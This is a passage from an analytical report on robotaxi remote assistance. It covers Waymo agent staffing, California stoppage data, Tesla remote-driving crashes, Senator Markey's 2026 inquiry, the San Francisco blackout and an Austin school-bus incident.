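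The estimates are also uncertain because some of the 70 agents may have been doing the Event Response Team's other work. If 20 were dealing with collisions and towing, the remaining 50 would each cover 476 miles of driving an hour, and the upper limit for 30-second sessions would fall to one every four miles. Waymo plans its staffing with records of requests by city and hour, so it probably has more agents on duty on a Friday evening than before dawn. The weekly total of 11,760 hours is right if 70 is the average, but too high if 70 is closer to the peak.

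### A lower limit from California

The CPUC requires larger robotaxi services to report "stoppage events", in which a car stops for 120 seconds or more and cannot proceed without outside assistance, for example from an agent. Hubbard (2026) analysed the data for July to September 2026 in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo's cars made 161,824 "remote assistance stops" while driving 33.3 million miles in California. Hubbard does not define the term, but these are probably the stoppage events that involved remote assistance.

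That is 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, or one every 206 miles. Sessions must be more frequent, because the count excludes stops shorter than two minutes and sessions in which the car kept moving. If the same rate applied across the fleet in February, the cars got help at least once every 206 miles and, assuming 30-second sessions, at most once every 2.8 miles.

Waymo objects that the stoppage count can overstate how much its cars need people. It argued in its CPUC filing that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain the car needed an agent's help to move on. The objection is reasonable, since a car behind a double-parked van might have moved off when the van did. But giving unnecessary help still takes up just as much of an agent's time.

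Long stops account for only a small part of Waymo's staffing. At the California rate, four million miles a week would produce nearly 20,000 long stops, or about 1.7 per agent-hour. If each took five minutes of an agent's attention, they would fill 14% of the average shift. The rest would go to shorter sessions, the aftermath of collisions and waiting for requests. An agent may spend much less than five minutes on a long stop if the car spent most of it waiting for a free agent.

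There were about four of these stops for every 100 rides, but 47.9% of the miles were driven without a passenger. The average ride covered 4.25 miles, so if stops are equally common per mile with and without a passenger, about two rides in every 100 include one.

Hubbard concludes that the need for remote help grows with miles driven rather than with rides. Between the second and third quarters, Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% and its rides fell by 3%, but stops per mile did not change. Two quarters are a short record, but the finding is plausible because a car that cannot get past roadworks needs an agent whether or not anyone is inside. Empty driving therefore adds to the cost of agents without bringing in fares.

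Waymo says improvements to its software have "materially reduced" requests per mile, but long stops, the part of the workload that outsiders can see, did not become less frequent per mile over those six months. Both can be true because short and precautionary requests could have become rarer while long stops did not. Waymo was also preparing to enter new areas during this period, and unfamiliar streets may have offset some of the improvement.

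### A growing fleet and no newer count of agents

Waymo does not appear to have updated its figure of 70 agents since February, although its fleet has grown. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo keeps secret its exact fleet size and the number of vehicles in service. Recalls offer an occasional check on fleet size, because a company must tell the federal road safety regulator how many driving systems are affected.

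A recall that Waymo reported to NHTSA in December 2025 covered 3,067 fifth-generation systems running software released before 5 November. Another recall, in the spring of 2026, covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to NHTSA's records. Linear interpolation between the two totals gives about 3,500 systems in mid-February. If all of them were in the fleet, the February ratio was 50 cars per agent rather than 43. However, the recall totals may include cars that never carried passengers. In June, NHTSA (2026) acknowledged a further recall of 3,871 systems, all of the fifth generation.

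*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October and reported a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reported that Waymo also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026. For each fleet size, the table shows how many cars there would be per agent if Waymo kept the February number of agents, and how many agents it would need if it kept the February ratio.

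| Vehicles in the fleet | Vehicles per agent with 70 on duty | Agents on duty at the February ratio | People needed on 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 43 | 70 | 294 |
| 4,000 | 57 | 93 | 392 |
| 8,000 | 114 | 187 | 784 |
| 20,000 | 286 | 467 | 1,960 |

As with Cruise, a larger pool of agents would save only a little labour. If the agents were busy 86% of the time in February, as in the earlier example, a fleet of 20,000 cars would need about 425 agents rather than 467 to answer the same share of requests without a wait. Waymo expects the rate of requests to keep falling and says its staffing will change accordingly.

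If long stops continued at the California rate and each car drove as far as it did in February, 20,000 cars would make about 131,000 long stops a week. At five minutes each, those stops alone would keep 65 agents busy day and night.

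## Zoox, Tesla and the Senate inquiry of 2026

Outsiders could estimate how much help Waymo's agents gave because the company had published both its mileage and the number of agents on duty. Zoox's robotaxis drove more than 3 million miles and carried nearly 1 million riders in less than a year of public service, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). But Zoox does not appear to have published a count of tacticians or a ratio of tacticians to vehicles, and it would not tell Fortune (2024) exactly how many vehicles it had.

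### How TeleGuidance works

Zoox calls its remote assistance TeleGuidance. According to Zoox's letter to Markey, the tactician's tool shows what the system sees and hears, along with its planned next move. Showing the planned move is useful because a stopped car that is about to pull out looks the same on camera as one that is stuck.

A 2024 *New York Times* report, quoted in NextDraft's *Me and My RC*, describes what happens when a Zoox car meets an unfamiliar construction zone. A short message appears on a technician's screen. The technician uses a mouse to draw a line around the construction and sends it to the car as a new route. NextDraft asks, half joking, whether this means people are riding in remote-controlled cars. Zoox says the line is a suggestion, and that the system decides whether and how to follow it. In other sessions, the technician only helps the car assess the scene.

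Accounts differ on whether tacticians watch cars that have not asked for help. The Robot Report, describing an earlier stage of testing, wrote that staff monitored each ride in real time because the cars had no steering wheel or safety driver. NHTSA noted in an exemption letter to Zoox that tacticians would "monitor the operation to ensure passenger and vehicle safety". Zoox told Markey that TeleGuidance monitors the fleet, but that tacticians are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. Both statements can be true if monitoring now means watching for alerts rather than video of every trip. The difference greatly affects staffing, since 100 cars would need 100 people on duty if one person watched each car, but only five to seven at Cruise's ratio.

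Zoox's headcount alone would not show how much remote help its cars need. Its job advertisement *Manager / Senior Manager, Command & Control Operations* describes a "Fusion Center" with three teams, whose work includes customer service and testing as well as remote help. Zoox's small size would also distort any ratio of miles to tacticians. Three million miles spread over a year is about 340 miles an hour around the clock, which is what a single Waymo agent covered on average in February 2026. Zoox runs more than one centre, so it needs several tacticians on duty however capable its cars are. Fewer miles per tactician than at Waymo would therefore not show that Zoox's cars needed more help.

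### Fewer cars when tacticians are busy

Zoox monitors how busy its tacticians are across all its centres. If they have too much work, it can bring in more tacticians, transfer sessions to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available to riders.

A hypothetical fleet has 200 cars in service, each needing help 3% of the time, and ten tacticians on duty, six of whom are busy on average. If bad weather doubled the need for help, the work would require 12 tacticians and the queue would keep growing. Reducing the fleet to 133 cars would bring the average down to eight, which the centre could handle. The burden would then fall on people trying to book a ride, who would wait longer or get no car, rather than on passengers in stopped cars.

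The method is too slow for a sudden burst of requests because cars carrying passengers have to finish their trips. If trips last 15 minutes and start at random times, half of those cars still have passengers seven and a half minutes after Zoox stops taking bookings, and the empty ones still need to drive to a parking spot. There is enough time for this when a storm builds over an hour, but not when a failure makes every car request help within a minute.

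Zoox does not say how busy its tacticians must be before it withdraws cars, or how often it has done so. The frequency of these withdrawals would show how often a shortage of tacticians, rather than of cars or customers, limited the service.

Zoox says its cars can still pull over by themselves after losing their connection. Getting one moving again may be harder than with an ordinary car, because a roadside crew cannot get in and drive it.

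### Remote driving at Tesla

According to its letter to Markey of 26 March 2026, Tesla lets staff drive a car remotely if every other option fails, which Zoox says its tacticians never do. Tesla's staff can also give the car advice, change its path or destination, restart its systems, or nudge it a short distance forwards or backwards. They can take direct control only at 2 mph or less and only if the system grants access, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. In its answer on cybersecurity, Tesla gives a slightly stricter condition, that direct control can begin only when the car is stationary. The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's health before it accepts commands.

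Tesla says remote driving lets it promptly move a car out of a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. This helps when a car is blocking a street, but it is risky because the remote driver sees the road through cameras and after a delay. Tesla gave no latency figure. According to research that Markey's office cites, a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and a car traveling at 10 mph moves 4.4 feet in that time.

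Whether a car that is sometimes driven remotely counts as Level 4 depends on what it needs the remote driver for. In SAE's example, a system is Level 3 if a remote person drives the car past an obstacle. In the independent newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) argues that remote driving does not disqualify Tesla from Level 4, which requires a system to reach a safe stop without relying on a human. On that reading, a Level 4 car could stop safely by itself and then have a person drive it. But Tesla's reason for using remote driving implies that its cars sometimes stop in places where they should not stay.

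### Five crashes during remote driving

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. For nearly a year, Tesla was the only one of these companies to redact every crash description, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Tesla removed the redactions in May 2026. Two of the 17 crashes involved a remote driver, and three more such crashes have followed.

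| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed | Tesla listed a remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | Metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026 | Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026 | Houston | Hidden tree stump | 2 mph | Yes |
| August 2026 | Dallas | Parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Yes |
| August 2026 | Austin | Dumpster in an alley | About 1 mph | Yes |

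The July 2025 crash caused a minor injury, and the other four damaged only property. In each of the two earliest crashes, a Tesla employee riding in the car had asked for help. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports that the Houston car had stopped on a dead-end road and that the operator was trying to recover it from a grassy slope.

Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* that the Dallas car was stuck between a concrete mixer and the SUV. At 0.4 mph, a delay of 300 milliseconds adds about two inches of travel. Two inches might matter in a gap that narrow, but a poor view of the car's sides could explain the collision equally well. All five cars were travelling below Tesla's 10 mph limit, so the limit reduced the likely damage but did not prevent the crashes.

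Lambert points out that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is bound to be true, because companies file these reports only about crashes, and Tesla does not disclose how many takeovers succeeded. Its driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September 2026, according to Motorhead, and were involved in three of the five crashes. Those three crashes would represent 0.15% of takeovers if staff took over once every 1,000 miles (about 2,000 times), but 15% if they took over once every 100,000 miles (about 20 times). The first rate might be acceptable for manoeuvres at walking pace, but the second would be alarming.

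Motorhead counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in all, so people were driving remotely in about one in nine of them. None of the more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote driver. That fits both companies' statements that their staff only advise. The reports are weaker evidence about the quality of the advice, since a system can crash while following a bad suggestion.

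Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. NHTSA classifies crashes by the type of automation that companies report as engaged, so a crash can count as one of the automated system even when a person was steering from an office. A search of only the driver-type field would have missed the two earliest cases.

### Fourteen questions to seven companies

Senator Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026 and asked for answers by 17 February. Aurora and Waymo met the deadline. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox replied on 3 March, and Tesla replied on 26 March. Markey's staff sent follow-up questions, and he published a report on 31 March.

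Eleven of the 14 questions were about how remote assistance operates, including its frequency, its latency and the number of agents at each centre. The others were about crashes, training and internal policies, such as the ratio of agents to vehicles. Only Waymo gave a figure for its agents, saying about 70 were on duty. May Mobility said it employed "a relatively small number".

Markey also asked each company to describe any crash or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional answered that it had had none. Aurora replied that its agents do not operate the trucks, which does not rule out a crash caused by an agent's bad advice. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to their federal crash reports, and Waymo claimed confidentiality. Tesla did not answer the question. Two of its cars had already crashed under remote control, but the descriptions of those crashes were still redacted.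 Markey's report criticized Tesla for withholding how often its staff intervene, but did not mention either crash.

Markey also found that Waymo was the only company with agents overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of agents had no US driver's licence. When he opened the inquiry, he had warned that hostile actors might seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". That danger depends on both where agents work and what their tools let them do. Tesla, whose staff can drive its cars remotely, employs all of them in the United States, while Waymo says that none of its agents, in any country, can start driving one of its cars.

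On latency, the companies gave Markey's office these figures, some of them only in reply to the follow-up questions.

| Company | One-way latency, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Aurora | None given |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 from agent to car |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Tesla | None given |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from those abroad |
| Zoox | At worst 333 |

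Markey's report cites this spread as evidence of serious risk, but also states that no research has established what latency would make remote assistance dangerous. The 300-millisecond figure comes from research on remote driving, so it applies most directly to Tesla, but there is no Tesla latency figure to compare it with.

### How often agents intervene

Markey asked how many remote assistance sessions cars have per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of sessions a person's input changes the car's driving plan. No company answered either question. Aurora replied only that the frequency "varies".

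Motional came closest, reporting that static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions to about 6%, which it credits to better lane changes and avoidance. Those shares are consistent with either a large fall in the need for help or no fall at all. Suppose Motional's cars had 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 involving static obstacles and 10 with other causes. If the other causes still produce 10 interactions over the same distance, static obstacles now produce fewer than one, and the total has fallen by almost 90%. If the total is still 100, static obstacles produce six, and the other causes have grown from 10 to 94. Motional's engineers presumably know which is closer to the truth, but outsiders would need the change in total interactions over a given distance to tell.

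Markey argues that companies promising to make roads safer by removing human error should publish how often their cars use remote assistance, so the public knows how much the companies still rely on humans. The report adds that many of the cars pull over if they lose contact with their remote agents, and treats this as further evidence of dependence. This is good evidence that the cars need people to complete some trips, but it does not show that they need people to stay safe, because a car of this kind should be able to pull over without help.

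Aurora, May Mobility, Nuro, Tesla and Waymo all cited confidential business information as a reason for leaving out details. Waymo gave the fullest explanation, arguing that the data would reveal its engineering progress and growth plans to competitors. Markey counters that the public interest outweighs such concerns when companies make bold claims about safety. Waymo's argument is strong for a breakdown by city, hour and type of request, which could reveal where its software struggles. It is much weaker for one annual fleet-wide figure, which is roughly what Cruise released in 2023.

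Companies may also overestimate the harm from disclosure. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if its crash data became public. After Tesla released the crash descriptions, Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the fault of Tesla's system and that disclosure had improved the company's image. Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish data, but it does not justify withholding the data from a regulator. Waymo objected to putting the information in a letter that others might publish "without legal assurance of proper protections". A confidential filing with NHTSA could provide that assurance, though the public would learn nothing from it directly.

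May Mobility objected mainly that there was no standard way of counting. Markey's report does not address this directly, but the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) promised a bill with "robust reporting requirements", and writing a reporting rule includes writing a common definition. The objection is therefore valid for figures that each company defines for itself, but not as an argument against a rule. California already wrote a common definition for long stops by setting a threshold of 120 seconds. May Mobility also argued that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves, which is a good reason to date each figure and update it regularly.

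Waymo argued that the raw number of requests for help is "not material" to understanding how well its system performs. Its cars make some requests as a precaution, which supports this argument, since a careful system may request help more often than a reckless one. Markey's report counters that frequent help undermines claims of autonomy. Waymo has the better argument about requests, but Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed the car's plan, and that figure would exclude many of the precautionary requests.

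Waymo's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. It says that request counts reveal little about the system's performance, yet it wants to protect the frequency data because competitors would gain "deep insights" into its engineering progress. It also cites falling requests per mile as a sign of improvement. These claims are compatible only if something other than the raw count is revealing, such as the proportion of sessions that changed the plan, in which case that proportion is the figure most worth reporting.

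Waymo's remaining point, which Markey's report does not address, is that its system resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. That is a reason to publish the number of requests agents do answer, since the figure should make Waymo look better. The share resolved without an agent is less useful on its own because it depends on how quickly agents answer, and therefore on staffing. If a car frees itself after ten seconds, its request counts as resolved without an agent when the agent takes 15 seconds to answer, but not when the agent takes five.

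Nuro and Waymo also cited security concerns. That is a sensible reason to withhold network designs and operating manuals, but it is hard to see how an attacker could use an annual average.

The most defensible figure would be the number of sessions per thousand miles in which an agent's answer affected what the car did, under one definition for all companies. It would need to include confirmations, because these one-word answers can matter as much as a new path, as the school bus case in Austin showed. Markey's wording, about input that "alters the vehicle's driving plan", could exclude cases where a car waits for permission and then carries out its original plan.

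### Congress and NHTSA since the report

Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January 2026, before the inquiry began. It would make NHTSA require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). Representative Kevin Mullin had introduced it in the House in July 2025. Data on stoppages would cover part of the agents' workload, but not the shorter sessions or those in which the car keeps moving. The bill Markey promised in March would go further by setting standards for agents' location, latency and qualifications.

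In July 2026, Mullin introduced a separate bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. It would create standard procedures for companies whose cars encounter emergency crews (Maxwell, 2026, *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*). Neither of Mullin's bills appears to have become law by early December.

A draft House bill would stop states and cities from regulating vehicles with automated driving systems once a company has filed a safety case with NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive, though it might leave room for some rules on vehicles already in use. If the ban covered state reporting rules and no federal rule replaced them, the public would lose its best evidence of how often Waymo's cars need help, which is California's data on long stops. Representative Lori Trahan called the draft "incredibly important" but asked for more data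 on unexpected stoppages.

Markey had asked NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, to investigate how the industry uses remote assistance. The agency does not appear to have opened an investigation. In a May notice about its crash-reporting order, NHTSA wrote that the reporting obligations are specific to crashes. Companies must report some crashes within five days and others monthly. Under the order, they therefore do not have to report a remote assistance session that delays an ambulance or leaves a car in a junction for ten minutes unless there is also a crash.

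Federal officials have concentrated on vehicle design and driving behavior. In June, the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated vehicles (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). In July, it urged developers to stop their cars from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). The administration was also working on safety requirements for on-road behavior (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). NHTSA then asked for comments on its updated framework for automated vehicles. City transport officials replied in September with recommendations, which they published with NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026).

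Zoox told Markey that NHTSA's demonstration exemption for its cars expressly permits TeleGuidance and comes with training and reporting requirements. The agency could set similar conditions on remote assistance, including a requirement to count sessions, whenever a company seeks an exemption to run cars without ordinary controls. It has less leverage over companies such as Waymo, whose modified Jaguars do not need that kind of exemption.

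NHTSA is investigating Tesla for deploying the Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, in Austin without going through the exemption process, according to Bode (2026) in *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*. The deployment is a test of how firmly the agency will insist on that process. Tesla also has even more reason to rely on remote driving when a Cybercab gets stuck, because a roadside crew has no wheel to use.

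## The San Francisco power outage of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars sent more requests than its agents could keep up with. Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped short of unlit junctions with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

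### How the requests piled up

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Sometimes the system also requests that an agent confirm the car can go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars usually resolve their requests for remote assistance before an agent answers. They had less chance to do so during the outage, because traffic lights without power stayed dark. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars wait at a dark light until an agent has dealt with the request.

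The power failed at 1:09 pm and the outage peaked about two hours later, according to PG&E's timeline in Smart Cities Dive. Waymo detected some dark signals as early as noon, and says its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo has not explained why the surge came then. The sun set at about 4:55 pm that day, the last Saturday before Christmas, so darkness and heavy evening traffic may both have contributed.

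Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm, almost an hour after the surge began. Philip Koopman told Fortune that this was a failure of operational management, because too many cars needed help at once and Waymo should have stopped the service sooner. Waymo defended the delay by saying it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. PG&E's estimates of when power would return were also too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing on the outage in March 2026.

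Waymo's cars were still on the streets after it suspended the service. Cars with passengers finished their trips, and cars returning to a depot could still reach junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo had started recalling cars at about 3 pm because some of its own facilities had lost power. The city received the most reports of stopped cars between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension.

Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at 5:46 pm that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Mawakana replied to the first messages with a thumbs-up. At 8:24 pm she wrote that her teams had cleared all the locations before 7 pm, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). She apologized that nobody had told the mayor.

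### What the stopped cars blocked

At a CPUC conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later it released some figures. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car, and after more than 96% of these the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that number counts stops, not cars.

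Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by congestion, erratic drivers and routine road conditions. A rough calculation suggests that the outage still caused a large share of them. If all 829 cars had driven in the area for the full 11 hours at 10 mph, they would have covered about 91,000 miles. At California's summer 2026 rate of 4.9 long stops per 1,000 miles, they would have made about 450 long stops. Doubling the rate to allow for dense city streets gives 900, which leaves about 700 of the total unexplained.

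Waymo has not disclosed how long the cars stood still, but each of the 1,593 stops lasted at least two minutes, for a total of at least 53 hours. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, pointed out that shorter stops can also back up traffic when the lights are out. It complained that Waymo had also left out the number of confirmation requests and the response times.

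City records give the length of a few delays. Between 2 pm and midnight, San Francisco logged 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit vehicles, one of which lost 41 minutes. The fire department identified three cases:

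- At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for more fire engines.
- A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, which arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo car blocked a fire crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher who was on hold with Waymo at 5:45 pm was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

These records probably miss many incidents, because city staff put emergency work ahead of paperwork. The city also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, which by itself brought the fire department 58% more calls than on an average day.

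The call from Grant Avenue was one of 31 that emergency dispatchers made to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Waymo blamed these delays, too, on the surge in requests. The delays made it harder to put urgent cases first, because the people who knew which car was blocking an ambulance could not get through. The hotline had also failed during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text.

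### Why a shared pool was not enough

A shared pool of agents works well only while cars run into trouble at different times. A blackout gives every car in the area the same problem at once, so the workload depends on how many cars are there, and the agents' usual idle time covers only a small part of it.

If 1,000 cars sent a request at the same moment to 70 agents, the number Waymo reported having on duty in February 2026, and each session took 30 seconds, the agents would handle 140 cars a minute. The 30 seconds is an assumption, since Waymo says only that sessions typically last seconds. The last cars would wait seven minutes for an agent, and the average wait would be 3.3 minutes. Including the session itself, 790 of the cars would stand still for two minutes or longer.

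This assumes that all 70 agents are free, but they also serve Waymo's other cities. If half of them are busy elsewhere, the last cars wait 14 minutes.

The delay repeats at each dark junction. The table assumes that the 1,000 cars keep driving during the blackout and reach another dark junction after every minute of driving.

| Dark junctions where a car sends a request | Agents needed to prevent a lasting queue | Wait per request with 70 agents |
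|---|---|---|
| All | 334 | 5.6 minutes |
| One in four | 112 | 2.6 minutes |
| One in ten | 48 | Almost none |

If cars send a request at every junction, getting through ten junctions takes 71 minutes instead of 15. Hiring enough agents to prevent this would be very expensive, because filling 334 seats around the clock takes about 1,400 people on 40-hour weeks, and most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. If cars send requests at only one junction in ten, the agents already on duty can handle them without a queue.

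Stopped cars also create more work. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam might mean moving particular cars first. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival may answer the fifth car in a line while the first is still waiting. The Taxi Workers Alliance published a photograph of at least ten Waymo cars lined up at a junction in North Beach. That stretch of road has a stop sign rather than a traffic light, so a dark signal there cannot have caused the queue directly.

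The kind of pool failure shown in the worked example does not fully explain what happened that evening. Waymo's cars crossed just over 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every crossing had needed a 30-second session, the sessions would have totaled 58 hours of work, which 70 free agents could have finished in 50 minutes. If half the crossings had fallen within one hour, those agents would have been busy for only 42% of that hour.

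Since the answers were late, at least one of these assumptions must be badly wrong. Agents may have needed much longer than 30 seconds to judge a crowded, unlit junction. Far fewer than 70 agents may have been free and certified for this type of request, or cars stuck in traffic may have sent many requests for other reasons. Better tools would address the first problem, wider certification the second, and fewer requests the third. Waymo withheld the request counts and response times that would show which problem mattered most.

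The agents' location probably mattered very little, because the extra latency from an overseas centre is tiny compared with a wait of several minutes. At the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood nevertheless asked how Waymo could justify relying on people in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Tesla (2026) also used the outage to promote its US-based remote staff. It added that its cars had completed every ride that day, but those cars had drivers in them.

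### The Cruise stall of August 2023

A group of driverless cars had stalled in San Francisco before, for a different reason. On the night of 11 August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach and blocked traffic. Cruise said that a music festival on the other side of the city had overloaded the mobile networks, which delayed its connection to the cars. The CPUC had voted the day before to let Cruise and Waymo expand. SFMTA later objected that the CPUC had done so despite evidence that driverless cars had impeded first responders more than 50 times.

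If Cruise's explanation was right, a connection problem kept its agents from reaching the cars that night, and doubling the number of agents would not have helped. In December 2025, a faster network would have done little for Waymo's cars because their requests were arriving faster than agents could answer them. In both cases, the cars would have caused less disruption if they had moved out of the traffic lane without waiting for an answer.

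An earthquake could damage mobile networks while also blocking streets and cutting power to traffic lights. After the blackout, Koopman said regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Waymo's changes

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote assistance. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context for judging a dark signal. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals,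 so it can act before a long queue forms.

This approach gives up a human check to keep traffic moving. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the extra check. The 7,000 crossings give his view some support, but Waymo has not said how many of them an agent confirmed. Witnesses on social media reported Waymo cars driving through dark junctions without stopping, which is the error the confirmations were meant to prevent, but such reports are weak evidence.

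Waymo has been much vaguer about staffing. Mahmood referred to its "commitments to expand staffing", but at the same hearing Waymo's representatives would not say when capacity would grow or how many agents the company had relative to its fleet size. They also discussed paying workers from companies such as DoorDash to help stalled cars in person.

Waymo has given its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It also promised to keep a line open to the city during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. California now requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, so a repeat of the 53-minute call would break the law. The city also wants its own crews to stop moving stalled cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of its emergency department, said they had become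 "a default roadside assistance" for Waymo.

### Fireworks and floods in 2026

No blackout on the same scale appears to have tested these changes by early December 2026, but other events have stopped many cars at once. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Faster answers from agents could not have recharged those cars, but Waymo could have prevented much of the trouble by sending fewer cars to an event it knew about in advance.

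Waymo reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November and paused service at about 11 am (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, with more storms on the way, Waymo stopped all service in the city from 4 am. Lurie publicly thanked the company for the decision (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

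Waymo thus acted earlier each time, but this left people without the service in bad weather, when many of them may want it most. Like Zoox's limit on available cars, an early withdrawal requires some warning, and a substation fire happens without any.

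## The Austin school bus of January 2026

In Austin, Texas, a Waymo agent answered in time but gave the wrong answer, just over three weeks after the company's agents had answered too late during the San Francisco blackout.

### What happened on East Oltorf Street

At about 7:55 am on Monday 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop.

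According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the first vehicle to stop for the school bus was an empty Waymo coming the other way. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, and a fourth car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anyone.

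*NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) attributes the Waymo's request for remote assistance to the passing cars. That is plausible, because drivers who ignore a stopped bus make it look as if its signals are off. But the NTSB gives only the order of events, not the reason for the request.

The NTSB has not explained the agent's mistake either. The wording of the question may have made the mistake harder to catch, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. If the two questions had been asked separately, the system could have compared each answer with what its sensors had detected.

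### Why distance does not explain the error

The agent was working in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff did not cause this error. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. Waymo requires all its agents to hold a licence, and an agent in Michigan very probably had a US one.

Latency is also an unlikely cause. The car and the bus were both standing still, and the signals the agent missed were still active when the car drove off, so a picture half a second old would almost certainly have shown the same scene. Markey's office also asked why the car followed the advice, which is harder to answer.

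### Advice the system can check

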